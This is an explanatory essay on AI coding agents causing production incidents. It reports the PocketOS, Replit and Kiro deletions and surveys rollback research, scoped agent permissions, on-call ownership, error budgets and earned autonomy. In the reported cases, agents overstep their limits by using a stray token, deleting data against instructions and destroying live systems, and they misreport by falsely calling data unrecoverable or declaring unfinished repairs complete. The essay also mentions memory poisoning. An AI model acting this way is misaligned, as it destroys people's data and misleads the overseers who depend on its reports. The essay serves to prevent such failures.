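PocketOS sells software to car rental businesses and kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On 24 April 2026, an agent, the coding tool Cursor running one of Anthropic's Claude models, was working on a task in PocketOS's staging system. Its login details did not match the system it was trying to use, so it looked elsewhere on the machine and found a Railway token, a long password for programs, in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to tell Railway to delete a storage volume. The volume held the production database, which was gone nine seconds later, apparently along with its backups.

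Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. According to Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something else. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, the widest permission that Railway offered.

Railway already had a protection against this mistake, but only in its dashboard, the web page for managing an account. A customer who deleted a volume there had 48 hours to undo it, while the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently. The difference made some sense, because a person can click the wrong button, whereas someone who writes a script has usually decided beforehand what it should delete, and other scripts may depend on the deletion having happened. But an agent's deletions aren't planned in this way. It composes its commands as it goes,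 so its API calls involve no more forethought than a hurried click.

PocketOS was lucky to recover its data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway's first messages suggested neither the database nor any backup was recoverable. On Monday 27 April, the founder wrote that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. According to Abdelwahab, the API call made with the agent's token had also deleted the backups' records, which made the backups look unavailable on screen. But Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of fire or hardware failure, whether or not the customer has set up backups.

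Railway then changed the API to match the dashboard, so every deletion is now a soft deletion. The system marks the data as deleted and hides it, but erases it only after 48 hours. Railway also delays deleting backups.

A 48-hour delay before deletions become final would have made PocketOS's recovery simple, but it may be too short for other companies. Data deleted on a Friday afternoon would be gone by Sunday afternoon. PocketOS noticed its loss at once because its customers depended on the database, but a company that lost an archive it opened once a week might not notice until Monday. The delay should therefore be longer than the longest period the data goes unchecked. A longer delay adds storage costs and, for personal data, may conflict with laws that require prompt erasure.

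Soft deletion also protects only against the delete command. An agent with access to the database could overwrite every customer's address with a blank, and the addresses would be lost even though the volume was never deleted. Recovering them requires backups and a log of writes, which the agent must not be able to erase.

Abdelwahab recommends that customers connect agents through Railway's connection service, whose fixed set of tools supposedly makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because an agent may not use the service. The PocketOS agent found a token on the disk and called the API directly. A safer route reduces the risk only if the old one is closed or made equally safe, as Railway did when it changed the API.

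Abdelwahab also argues that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to carry on and may make it worse. People do this too, as when Knight Capital's engineers spread their fault to seven more servers while trying to reverse it. Agents differ from people more in how quickly they can act.

### Replit

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, an agent had deleted another production database. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the agent of Replit, which offers programming tools in the browser. He had told the agent to make no further changes. He wrote on X that it still ran a command that wiped the database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

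Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back. The agent answered that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that the deletion had destroyed every earlier version. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

The agent had probably not tested its answer. A user who believed it might have given up, or made the loss permanent by re-entering data over recoverable records. At PocketOS, the first people to judge the damage also wrongly thought the data was unrecoverable, because the backups had disappeared from the screen. The sensible course after a deletion is therefore to stop all writes and attempt a restore, whatever the agent says or the screen shows. A team that has rehearsed a restore will already know whether it can recover the data.

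Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones and added a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. The separation is more important, because the agent had deleted the data despite Lemkin's clear instruction to change nothing.

These two incidents became famous because the victims wrote about them, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents delete production data. Both victims got their data back, and the incidents show how much can depend on a copy that the agent could not reach.

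### Damage that is faster than an alert

Companies have worked to shorten the time between a bad deployment and its reversal. The workplace chat company Slack aimed to detect and repair bad deployments within 10 minutes automatically and within 20 by hand, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Slack — Deploy Safety* (2025). It also wanted to detect them before they reached 10% of its servers, without slowing development. Slack approached automation cautiously. Its engineers spent one quarter building automatic measurements for the main web program and another using alerts and manual rollbacks to check that the measurements matched real harm to customers, according to Slack's *deploy safety*.

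A case study by CircleCI (2026) describes similar work at Perk, one of its customers. There, 95% of rollbacks of the core program now finish within 3 minutes 48 seconds, down from 7 minutes 43 seconds. An incident in which Perk used the new rollback still took 31 minutes to resolve. Most of that time presumably went on noticing the problem and deciding what to do. Automatic rollback removes those steps, and Spotify's *What is an Auto-Rollback?* (2026) gives the resulting delay in seconds.

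None of this would have saved the PocketOS database. The whole incident took about nine seconds, compared with Slack's 10 minutes, and even a monitor that reacted in one second would have had nothing to roll back to. Stopping a bad deployment early limits the harm because the harm builds up with each request, but a deletion takes only one command. Once Railway's API had accepted that command, stopping the agent would have changed nothing.

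The system that receives the command therefore has to provide the protection. Railway could delay a deletion because it controlled the storage. Abdelwahab sums up Railway's design rule as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". PocketOS could have kept a copy with another provider, under a password kept away from the agent. Neither measure requires anyone to predict what an agent will do or to read an alert in time.

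The rule also applies to ordinary automation. On 19 October 2025, two copies of the same Amazon program were updating the internet addresses of the company's database service, DynamoDB. As paddo recounts, one copy stalled and then applied an outdated plan, and the other copy's clean-up routine deleted the record that had just gone live. DynamoDB was down for nearly three hours, and the resulting failures in other services lasted about fourteen. If the clean-up routine had been unable to delete a record in use, the race between the two copies would have done far less harm.

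Delaying every destructive action would be wasteful, because agents create and discard hundreds of temporary test databases, and each one would be kept for 48 hours. A provider can let customers label such resources as disposable when they create them. The agent should not be able to add the label later, or it could label a production database disposable just before deleting it.

### Research on undo for agents

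Databases have long offered transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or none do. Shops and banks also need to reverse tasks that involve several separate systems. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for long tasks, in which each step has a compensating step to reverse its effects. If the fourth step fails, the program runs the compensating steps for the third, second and first. Much of the recent research adapts either transactions or sagas to agents.

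*POLAR* (2026) describes how STRATUS, a 2025 system for repairing faults in cloud services, uses transactions. The system records a checkpoint, and its repair agent then carries out a limited series of actions, each of which goes onto a stack. Afterwards, STRATUS gives the fault a single severity score and compares it with the earlier score. If the service is worse off, an undo agent reverses the actions, starting with the last, and the repair agent can try something else. The rule that a repair must never leave the service worse than before is called transactional non-regression.

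STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier repair agents on two collections of simulated cloud faults. Undo therefore seems to make agents more capable as well as safer, because an agent that can reverse a failed attempt can safely try again.

The method works only for actions that can be fully reversed. An agent can lower a memory limit that it raised, but it cannot restore a deleted customer record from a list of commands. The severity number also has to include the harm in question. Reversing an agent's action can also erase other people's work. If an agent changes a setting from 10 to 20 and a colleague then changes it to 30, restoring 10 erases the colleague's decision. With hundreds of agents on one system, such overlaps would be common.

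SagaLLM, also from 2025, uses compensation. According to *POLAR*, a language model writes the compensating actions when it plans the task. This is better than improvising during a failure, and it is consistent with paddo's advice to write the correcting transaction before it is needed. But the same model can misunderstand both the task and its compensation, so a team should test the compensating steps as carefully as the others.

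A system can hold back actions that cannot be properly reversed. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) lets an agent work through a whole task while its outside effects wait. If the agent cancels 30 orders and writes to the customers, the system makes the cancellations in a reversible copy of the data and queues the messages. It then checks the whole sequence, including which results led to which actions and whose authority the agent used, before committing the data and releasing the messages. Chen and colleagues report fewer failures with irreversible effects and only modest delays and requests for approval. Holding actions back works less well when the agent needs an outside response to continue, such as a payment confirmation.

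*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) restricts an agent that plans service repairs to seven kinds of action. A small, separate program checks that each plan stays within its permitted scope and does not conflict with other plans. If the program rejects a plan, it returns the reason, and the agent has up to three attempts. This design does not depend on trusting the agent, though the agent can still choose a permitted action that is useless. *POLAR* instead grades each proposed action by how reversible it is, so that a system can block the least reversible ones before they run. The evaluated version did not simulate the full state that an action would leave behind, so it could miss indirect effects.

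An agent that can trigger its own rollback could erase good work. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can report that it is stuck and explain why, but a separate reviewer decides whether to roll back and a selector decides how far. The system rejects the request outright if the agent has done nothing since the last rollback, because restoring the same state would achieve nothing. After a rollback, the agent keeps its reflections on the failed attempt, which should make it less likely to repeat it.

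One experiment is relevant to where safeguards should be placed. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) gave agents network-management tasks through interfaces that ranged from raw commands to high-level requests. Agents using the higher-level interfaces succeeded more often and at lower cost, but the rate of damage to other customers' networks did not change. The underlying network limited that damage by keeping each customer's traffic separate. The samples were tiny, with 20 runs per interface on the simplest task and four when the researchers introduced faults, so this is weak evidence that the choice of interface doesn't affect the rate of damage.

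Few agents in use have any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and keep a memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that rolling back outside effects such as payments was rarer still. One reason is that most systems do not record what each action was based on. Suppose someone plants a false note in the memory of a shop's agent saying that a product is faulty, and the agent issues 40 refunds over a week because of it. The shop can easily delete the note, but to find the 40 refunds among thousands, it needs a record, made at the time, of which notes the agent relied on for each refund.

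Most of the evidence for these methods also comes from testbeds and code repositories. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, a review published in November 2026, found only one study of agent applications in production. A team that adopts agents now will get more from older measures, such as delayed deletion and separate backups, and can test them by deleting something unimportant and trying to restore it.

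## Ownership, permissions and on-call duty

Backups and delayed deletion give a team time to correct a mistake, but only if someone is responsible for noticing it. Under DevOps, the people who wrote the software have that responsibility.

### You build it, you run it

In *A Conversation with Werner Vogels* (2006), an interview by the computer scientist Jim Gray, Amazon's chief technology officer said, "You build it, you run it." Amazon's shop had begun as one large program, but by 2001 its parts were so entangled that it could no longer grow, and nobody clearly owned any of it. Amazon split it into hundreds of services and made one team responsible for each, from design to daily operation. Nobody outside a service could access its database directly. This restriction made ownership fair, because a team can hardly be held responsible for data that outsiders can change.

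The rule works through on-call duty. Team members take turns carrying a pager, now usually a phone, that rings when the service fails. If a developer ships a careless database query on Tuesday and it brings the service down at 3 a.m. on Thursday, the call wakes her or a close colleague. Because the team that wrote the code is woken when it fails, it has a strong reason to fix the cause before the next night.

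Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, says in the 2026 talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that engineers have less reason to fix a recurring fault when more people share on-call duty. If a fault wakes somebody twice a week, or 104 times a year, each engineer in a team of six gets up about 17 times a year. In a group of 100, each gets up about once and may never bother to fix the fault.

Vogels conceded that the arrangement was "painful at times", as quoted in intertwingly's *Collapsing the Stack* (2006). The post approves of the idea but expects it to favour developers who avoid depending on other people's software, since a dependency can fail too. Burnout is a more serious objection. Palcuie describes teams of about four in which someone may be woken at 3 a.m. and again at 4:30, then has to look presentable at a morning meeting. Another problem is that a good programmer may be poor at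 diagnosing a live failure, yet whoever is on duty has to handle even the worst night of the year.

Vogels said the rule had greatly improved the quality of Amazon's services. He gave no figures and was describing his own company, but the incentive is plausible.

### Authority, accountability and learning

Under the rule, the developer had the authority to change the service, was accountable for the result, and learned from what went wrong. Few companies needed to separate authority, accountability and learning, because all three belonged to one person or a small team.

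An agent can have the authority to merge code, deploy it and delete a database, but it doesn't lose sleep, pay or reputation when its change fails. A company can stop using the agent, though there is little reason to think this prospect makes the agent more careful.

Agents learn from incidents only in a limited way. Palcuie gives an example from the servers that run Claude, which save earlier calculations in a cache. If the cache is lost, they redo the work, and a graph then shows requests doubling just as errors appear. Claude concluded that demand had risen and that Anthropic needed more servers, and Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A written note in its instructions fixed this case, but Claude still confused correlation with cause in others. An engineer who had lost a night to the same mistake might have become warier of such coincidences in general.

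Accountability therefore has to rest with people, and there are several candidates.

The person who started the task knows its purpose and often chose the agent's permissions, but may not know the code. In Maestro's *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), Sylvain Kalache of Rootly, which sells incident-response tools, describes the usual first step in an outage as looking up who wrote the broken code and asking them to help. When an agent wrote the code, the person listed in the records may only have written a prompt. If a timer or another agent started the task, there may be no person listed.

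If someone reviewed the change, they have at least seen it. A person who approves 200 changes a day can be responsible for looking at them, but can't be expected to repair them all at night.

The agent's maker can correct a fault for every customer at once, as Anthropic did when it reversed its three changes to Claude Code. It is fair to blame the maker if an agent ignores a clear instruction. But the maker usually can't see the customer's systems, and it didn't choose the agent's task or permissions.

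The team that runs a service is the best choice to own the changes agents make to it. That team is on call whoever or whatever wrote a change, so it always has a reason to care whether the change works. It also has to control which agents may change its service and how much they may change in a day, because it would be unfair to wake the team at night for problems caused by other people's decisions.

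Even then, being woken while on call teaches a team little if it can't understand what failed. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Florian Herrengt, who describes a team on its fourth attempt to fix a bug. When someone asks where a feature's data comes from, the person who worked on the feature has to ask Claude, and nobody can tell whether the answer is true.

### Moral crumple zones

Companies may also assign accountability by blaming whoever was closest to the failure. Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

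One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the tank the operators used to estimate the amount stayed full. Managers had also put off dealing with filters that had caused trouble for weeks. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

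An engineer who supervises an agent can end up in a similar position. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness. But if a disastrous request looks just like the harmless ones and the engineer approves it too, the record will show that a human authorised it.

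People can also use the idea to excuse too much. An engineer who deliberately turns off an agent's confirmation prompts has made a real choice. A fair investigator would ask what the person could have known at the time and what they could have changed.

### The Kiro incident

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, an agent that Amazon makes and sells, had caused an outage two months earlier at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division. Amazon published a rebuttal the next day.

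| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | A service interruption; the rebuttal does not mention the deletion |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Extent | One system used by customers | Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions |
| Permissions | The same as the engineer's | A misconfigured role |
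| Approval | No second person had to approve | Peer review became mandatory for production access afterwards |
| Cause | A senior AWS employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable" because engineers had let AI act without intervention | User error |

The newspaper's sources also described a second outage, involving Amazon's Q Developer tool. Amazon said the claim that it had affected AWS was entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

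Both accounts of the Kiro outage describe an agent with too much access. Amazon did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment, and it told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The accounts differ on whether the cause was the agent's choice or its access.

Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Anyone with that role did have the permissions to delete the environment, but the agent also chose to delete it, and an engineer would seldom begin a repair by deleting a live system. Amazon's diagnosis is still the more useful one for preventing a repeat, because the right permissions would have stopped the deletion whatever the agent decided.

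"User error" is a less helpful description. If the permissions were broader than expected, the engineer may not have known. Someone else may have configured the role, and someone decided that AI tools should inherit their users' access. Calling the incident user error attributes it to the person nearest the agent and leaves the others out, as in Elish's cases. The parallel is only partial, because the engineer did let Kiro act and Amazon did not name anyone publicly.

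Amazon's claim of simple user error calls for caution because the company was defending a product it sells. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* questions the claim because of the new safeguards, but this is a weak objection, since companies often add safeguards against user error. The newspaper's sources were anonymous employees, and some staff doubted the company's push for AI tools. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no counts to check this against.

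### Why inherited permissions fail

Companies often give people more access than they need and rely on their judgement to limit how they use it. An engineer may have permission to delete 200 systems but delete only two a year, after asking colleagues. An agent that is given her permissions because it is doing her work may consider deletion every time it has a problem to solve. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* notes that agents often choose a tool with more privileges than the job requires.

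Vague instructions make this worse. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested whether coding agents given incomplete instructions for operations work stayed within the limits their users intended. They overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, according to *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026). The instructions were deliberately incomplete, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower, but a tired engineer might easily type "clean up the old servers" without listing them.

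Shared permissions also make records ambiguous. If an agent acts under an engineer's account, the log can't show which of them deleted a file. A rule that only a human may approve a change also fails, because the agent's approval comes from a human account. *AI in SRE*, a paper by Google's reliability engineers (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues), therefore requires agents to have identities that machines can tell apart from people's.

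The older alternative is a service account, an account for a program. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that companies tend to give these accounts long-lived passwords and permanent permissions that nobody reviews. This is riskier with an agent than with an ordinary program, which follows steps its developer wrote. An agent chooses its actions as it runs, based on material the developer never saw, and can pass work to other agents.

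### An identity for each agent, and permission for each task

Suppose an employee at the online shop asks an agent to find out why yesterday's refunds were late. A safer system, combining designs from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* and *AI Identity* (2026), would work as follows:

1. The shop's identity service checks which program is running and gives the agent an identity document of its own. The document is valid for minutes and renews automatically.
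2. The agent receives a token for this task. It names the employee, the task, the tools and kinds of action allowed, a spending limit and an expiry time. Here it permits reading refund records but not altering them.
3. To read the records, the agent sends its request to a vault that holds the database password. The vault checks the token and makes the request itself, so the agent never sees the password.
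4. If the agent needs to restart the payment queue, the identity service asks the employee on her phone. The agent can't answer for her.

The log then shows which agent acted and which person delegated the task. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) compares such a delegation to a contract because it sets out who granted the agent its authority, for what purpose and within what limits.

If the agent passes part of the work to a helper, the helper should get the same limits or tighter ones. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes research systems that issue credentials enforcing this rule. Another system it describes can cancel one person's delegation to a shared agent without affecting access that someone else granted separately. Ordinary companies may find such controls hard to set up with agents from several suppliers, because the industry has no standard format for recording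 a chain of delegations. *AI Identity* reports that industry guidelines and a project at NIST, the US standards agency, both treat the lack of a standard as a gap that blocks adoption.

Token expiry and narrow scope protect against different accidents. The PocketOS agent found an old token in an unrelated file, which it could not have used if the token had expired. But a deletion takes only one command, so an agent can do it even with a token that is valid for only minutes. Narrow scope is therefore more important. If Kiro's permissions had excluded deletion, it would have had to stop or ask.

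The drawback is that someone has to choose the scope before the work begins. If it is too narrow, the agent keeps asking for more permissions, and people get used to approving its requests. A team can reduce these requests by setting standard permissions for each kind of task, and it can leave deletion out of nearly all of them.

### Agents that answer the pager

When an agent wrote the code and nobody on the team knows it well, the team may want an agent to handle its failures too. How well agents do this depends heavily on the test.

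*SREGym* (2026) gives agents 90 problems in live test systems, and results differ by up to 40% between kinds of failure. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agents correctly diagnosed 72.6% of the failures and mitigated 78.5%. An agent can sometimes restore a service without knowing what was wrong, for example by restarting it.

Fu and colleagues set a harder standard with 20 tasks on running business applications. After each repair, a program kept sending traffic, then restarted the service or triggered the fault again. It also checked that the agent had not damaged data or changed anything outside its permitted scope. The best configuration, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of its trials. Letting models reason for longer raised the average pass rate only from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the mean cost more than doubled.

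Agents usually found a correct first step quickly, after a median of 3.3 minutes, but had much more trouble knowing when to stop. Across all models, they passed only 59% of the 1,638 trials in which they carried out every step of the reference solution. In about half of the failures, they declared success before the service had recovered. In most of the others, they failed a safety check, often by making a further change that spoiled the repair.

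Partial repairs are even more worrying for anyone on call, because an engineer who trusts an agent's report of success could stop working while the service is still broken. Agents made only some of the necessary fixes in 595 trials on tasks with several faults. They declared the task complete in 549 of those trials, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

Few studies compare automated systems with people. Fu and colleagues cite a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. The test covered only databases, so the gap may be smaller for other kinds of systems.

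Tian and colleagues set even harsher conditions, introducing about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at once, and letting the agent act every two minutes. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts and locating faults. No method repaired more than 2.4% of faults in time. A simple program following fixed rules came second. One method left users with about 50% more failed or slow requests than doing nothing.

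These results are weak evidence about the best agents, because the researchers used two cheaper models and spent under $8 a run. Each fault also disappeared after 4 to 12 minutes, and few teams face 60 faults in an hour. The test does show that an agent can recognise a fault and still be too slow to repair it when several happen together.

Palcuie's experience at Anthropic suggests keeping people on call and having Claude gather evidence for them. He says that Claude can't yet replace them, but that it does this faster than any person could. On New Year's Eve he asked it about a rise in server errors. It found about 200 accounts all sending exactly 22 images, then traced some 4,000 accounts created in the same period, and concluded that the cause was fraud, whereas Palcuie would have reported an ordinary bug.

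Google has gone further by letting its AI Operator handle minor incidents alone, though a person must approve critical operations, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. AI Operator can't run commands on the infrastructure directly. A separate system does a dry run of each action, checks that it relates to an open incident, and sends it to a person if the risk looks high. AI Operator has been used in thousands of incidents, but that figure doesn't show how often it succeeded. Google has firmer evidence for using AI to assist engineers. In a controlled comparison, showing engineers an AI-written hypothesis cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%.

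An agent that repairs faults can also weaken the incentive behind Vogels's rule. If it restarts a leaking program every night, nobody has to get up, so the leak doesn't get fixed. Palcuie worries about this loss of "pain". A team can partly make up for it by counting each automatic repair as if it had woken someone and fixing the most frequent causes first.

### Whether engineers lose the skill to take over

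People still have to take over when the agent fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automation makes this harder in industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to a human operator.

The operator then takes over only when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal work. But skills fade without use, and knowledge of a system develops through working with it and seeing the results. The operator also lacks a sense of the system's current state. Manual operators, Bainbridge notes, would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

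She also warned that early automation may look safer than it is, because its first supervisors learned their skills by doing the work manually, and later generations will not have that experience. Agents may look safer than they are for the same reason, since many of the engineers now supervising them learned their trade before agents existed.

Suppose a team of six handles 120 incidents a year, or 20 each. If an agent resolves 80% of them, each person handles only the four a year that the agent couldn't solve. If agents also produce so many changes that incidents rise tenfold, each person handles 40 difficult incidents a year, twice the original 20. The team then gets plenty of practice but may not be able to keep up with the work.

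Engineers raised this concern repeatedly in 2026. Great Circle (2026) argues that engineers lose awareness of their systems before they lose debugging skill. Someone who worked on a service last week may notice an odd reading that a newcomer would miss. InfoQ (2026) reports a discussion of the "Leftover Principle", under which people are left with only the strange and difficult problems. *AI Coded It, AI Shipped It, Who Owns It?* (Bird, 2026), written for PagerDuty, makes a similar case. PagerDuty sells on-call software and its own agent, but it does not yet let agents ship its code.

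Papapanagiotou and colleagues disagree. They write that trying to preserve "unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive" and that engineers should design the limits agents work within. Google is preparing for up to four times as many changes, and manual work can't grow at that rate. Engineers' time may well be better spent making a type of failure impossible than practising how to repair it.

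But Google's own design weakens the argument. AI Operator passes an incident to a person when it can't find the cause or when the case is outside its safe limits. As long as it does, somebody needs the skill to take over. AI Operator also hands over its notes, which should help someone who lacks a sense of the system's state, but that person still has to judge whether the notes are right.

There is little evidence about skill on either side. Palcuie and Bird argue from experience and don't measure how well engineers perform before and after adopting agents. Palcuie also gives a counterexample, in which a colleague who had been on his team for two or three months and had no on-call training used Claude to find the cause of a crash before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs. But AI can make inexperienced engineers faster without teaching them when to doubt it. Palcuie thinks a newcomer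 would also have believed Claude's wrong explanation of the lost cache.

Airlines deal with a similar problem by requiring pilots to practise in simulators and fly some segments manually. Bird points out that software incidents are harder to rehearse because they rarely repeat and each new version of an agent fails differently. Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift.

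A software team could do something similar by giving people the first attempt at a random quarter of the incidents that an agent would normally resolve. In the example with 120 incidents, this would raise each person's share from four to eight a year. Some repairs would take longer, so the team should choose only incidents where a delay does little harm. In the other incidents, the engineer on call can write down a diagnosis before reading the agent's.

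## Error budgets and how much autonomy a track record justifies

A team responsible for an agent's changes has to decide how much the agent may do without asking. One common proposal is to give more freedom to an agent with a good record. Google's reliability engineers have long applied a similar rule to teams of people.

### How an error budget works

Google does not try to make its services perfectly reliable. According to *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, each further improvement in reliability can cost 100 times as much as the last. Users seldom notice the difference, because their phones and mobile networks fail more often than the service does.

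Product managers therefore set a target below 100%, and the error budget is the amount of failure the target allows. A target of 99.9% over 30 days allows failure for 0.1% of 43,200 minutes, or 43.2 minutes. Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always running. With the same target, a service that receives a million requests may fail 1,000 of them.

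Developers may release as often as they like until the error budget runs out. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out the rules for an imaginary online game. If the game has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all changes except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent bugs. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a postmortem, and the chief technology officer settles disputes. Thurgood describes the freeze as permission to concentrate on reliability and states that it is not a punishment.

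### Why both sides accepted the rule

Google's developers and reliability engineers had the usual opposing incentives, so the amount of testing or the length of a canary run could depend on who negotiated better. The error budget replaced this bargaining with a reliability target agreed in advance and a measurement from a monitoring system that neither side controlled.

Developers could now take risks without asking permission. But if those risks used up the budget, their own next launch had to wait, so they began to ask for more testing as the budget ran low. The reliability engineers no longer had to aim for "zero outages", as O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* explains, and had no reason to block a launch whose risk fit within the budget.

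The rule works only if someone has the authority to stop launches, and a strict freeze can be hard to enforce. Google Cloud (2018) concedes that if an outage uses up a month's error budget in one day, freezing releases for a month may not be acceptable in practice. It recommends at least slowing releases drastically.

Error budgets have an advantage when agents multiply the number of changes, because they limit total failure rather than failure per change. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and each faulty change causes the equivalent of 20 seconds of complete failure. At 100 changes a day, a service loses 20 minutes in 30 days and stays within its 43.2-minute budget. At 1,000 changes a day, it uses up the whole budget in about six and a half days, even though the change failure rate is the same.

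But the incentive works only on the people who own the service and control the agent. A freeze would also stop their own changes, so a team might reserve part of the budget for agents and pause only the agents when that part is used up.

### Autonomy that an agent can earn and lose

An error budget controls how often a team may release. The parallel proposal for agents controls which actions they may take without approval.

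*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that repairs a large cloud provider's network. Its agents start by suggesting repairs. They can progress to making repairs that a person has approved, then to making repairs that a person reviews afterwards, and then to working alone on approved kinds of incident. To be promoted, an agent must perform well for a minimum period on several measures, such as how often its repairs need a rollback and how often people override it. If an agent fails too often on one kind of incident, the system automatically demotes it for that kind.

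Malik, who works at Microsoft, reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood failures and have caused no critical incidents. But the paper doesn't give the number of incidents, so it is hard to know how strong this evidence is.

Other designs make promotion harder than demotion. In both *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) and *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), software can lower an agent's autonomy level, but only a person can raise it. This is sensible because a mistaken demotion usually just delays work. Both also set the level separately for each skill, so a sales agent could assess new customers alone while still only shadowing contract negotiations.

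### GitLab's five levels

GitLab, which makes software for storing and testing code, has published the rules its own developers follow. GitLab's *AI-Assisted Development Playbook* defines five levels:

| Level | What people do | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | Write everything | Suggests completions |
| 2. Pair | Design and review | Writes the code |
| 3. Conductor | Steer closely | Carries out one task from start to finish |
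| 4. Orchestrator | Manage several agents | Works on parallel tasks |
| 5. Harness | Set the architecture and the standard of quality | Does everything else |

To move beyond the first level, a team has to show that its code repository is ready by scoring it from 0 to 3 on automated checks, written guidance for agents, depth of testing and review practice. It needs at least a 2 on each. A 2 for review practice means that the repository lists the owners of each part of the code and includes a checklist for reviewers.

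This gate depends on the agent's surroundings, so it remains useful after the model changes. But it is the only gate, and the playbook sets no failure rate at which a team should return to a lower level. One recommended check fails if the number of tests falls, which stops an agent from deleting tests but not from changing the refund a test expects from $8 to $10.

GitLab describes a project in which four engineers merged 259 merge requests in two weeks, with agents writing 95% of the code. It credits the checks and documents that were in place from the first day. The example is good evidence of speed, but it doesn't include the number of merge requests that later needed repair.

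### KubeStellar's acceptance rates

The KubeStellar project does use a track record. Andy Anderson of IBM Research began building its Console, a dashboard for the server-management system Kubernetes, in December 2025 with no human team. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (Anderson, 2026) describes a program that looked for quality problems four times a day and opened tasks for agents to fix them. A file recorded how many of the agents' pull requests were merged or closed in each category, and the program used these figures to decide what to look for next.

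Accessibility requests had a 62% acceptance rate, so the program gave that category a weight of 0.93. In the operator category, 11 requests were merged and 129 closed, an acceptance rate of 8%. The program set that category's weight to zero and stopped creating operator tasks, as it does for any category below 20%.

This saved Anderson from reading many poor requests, but it has two weaknesses. A category with a weight of zero produces no new requests, so it can't improve its record even if a better model becomes available. An error budget, by contrast, recovers as old failures drop out of the four-week window. Small samples are also unreliable. If the true acceptance rate is 30%, there is a 15% chance that fewer than two of the first ten requests are accepted, which would put the category below the threshold. Allowing a few trial tasks a month in blocked categories would help with both.

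At first the weights changed only where the agents worked, and Anderson still approved their proposals. In April 2026 Anderson added Hive, a system whose agents can merge changes themselves once the checks pass. Changes to high-risk parts of the code still need human review, however confident the agent is.

### Accepted changes that do not work

An acceptance rate measures whether reviewers approved a change, not whether it worked. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster or less wasteful, and reran 30 of those that were merged. Eighteen met the researchers' standard for delivering the improvement, three improved less than claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or made matters worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the software's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover.

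An agent's earlier record in a project predicted whether its fixes would be accepted better than the contents of the fixes did. Agents with the best records had an acceptance rate of 70%, compared with 31% to 37% for those with weaker records. Agents may simply do better work in some projects. But if reviewers relax because earlier requests went well, an agent could earn more autonomy partly through approvals that its record made easier to get.

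Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) similarly found in *Beyond Bug Fixes* that a successful merge was not a reliable sign of good code. They used an automatic code checker to find problems introduced by each of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents.

A better record would count a change as successful only after it had run in production for some time. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that about half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days of a merge came in the first week, so a team that waited only a week would still miss many faults.

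### What 300 changes without a failure prove

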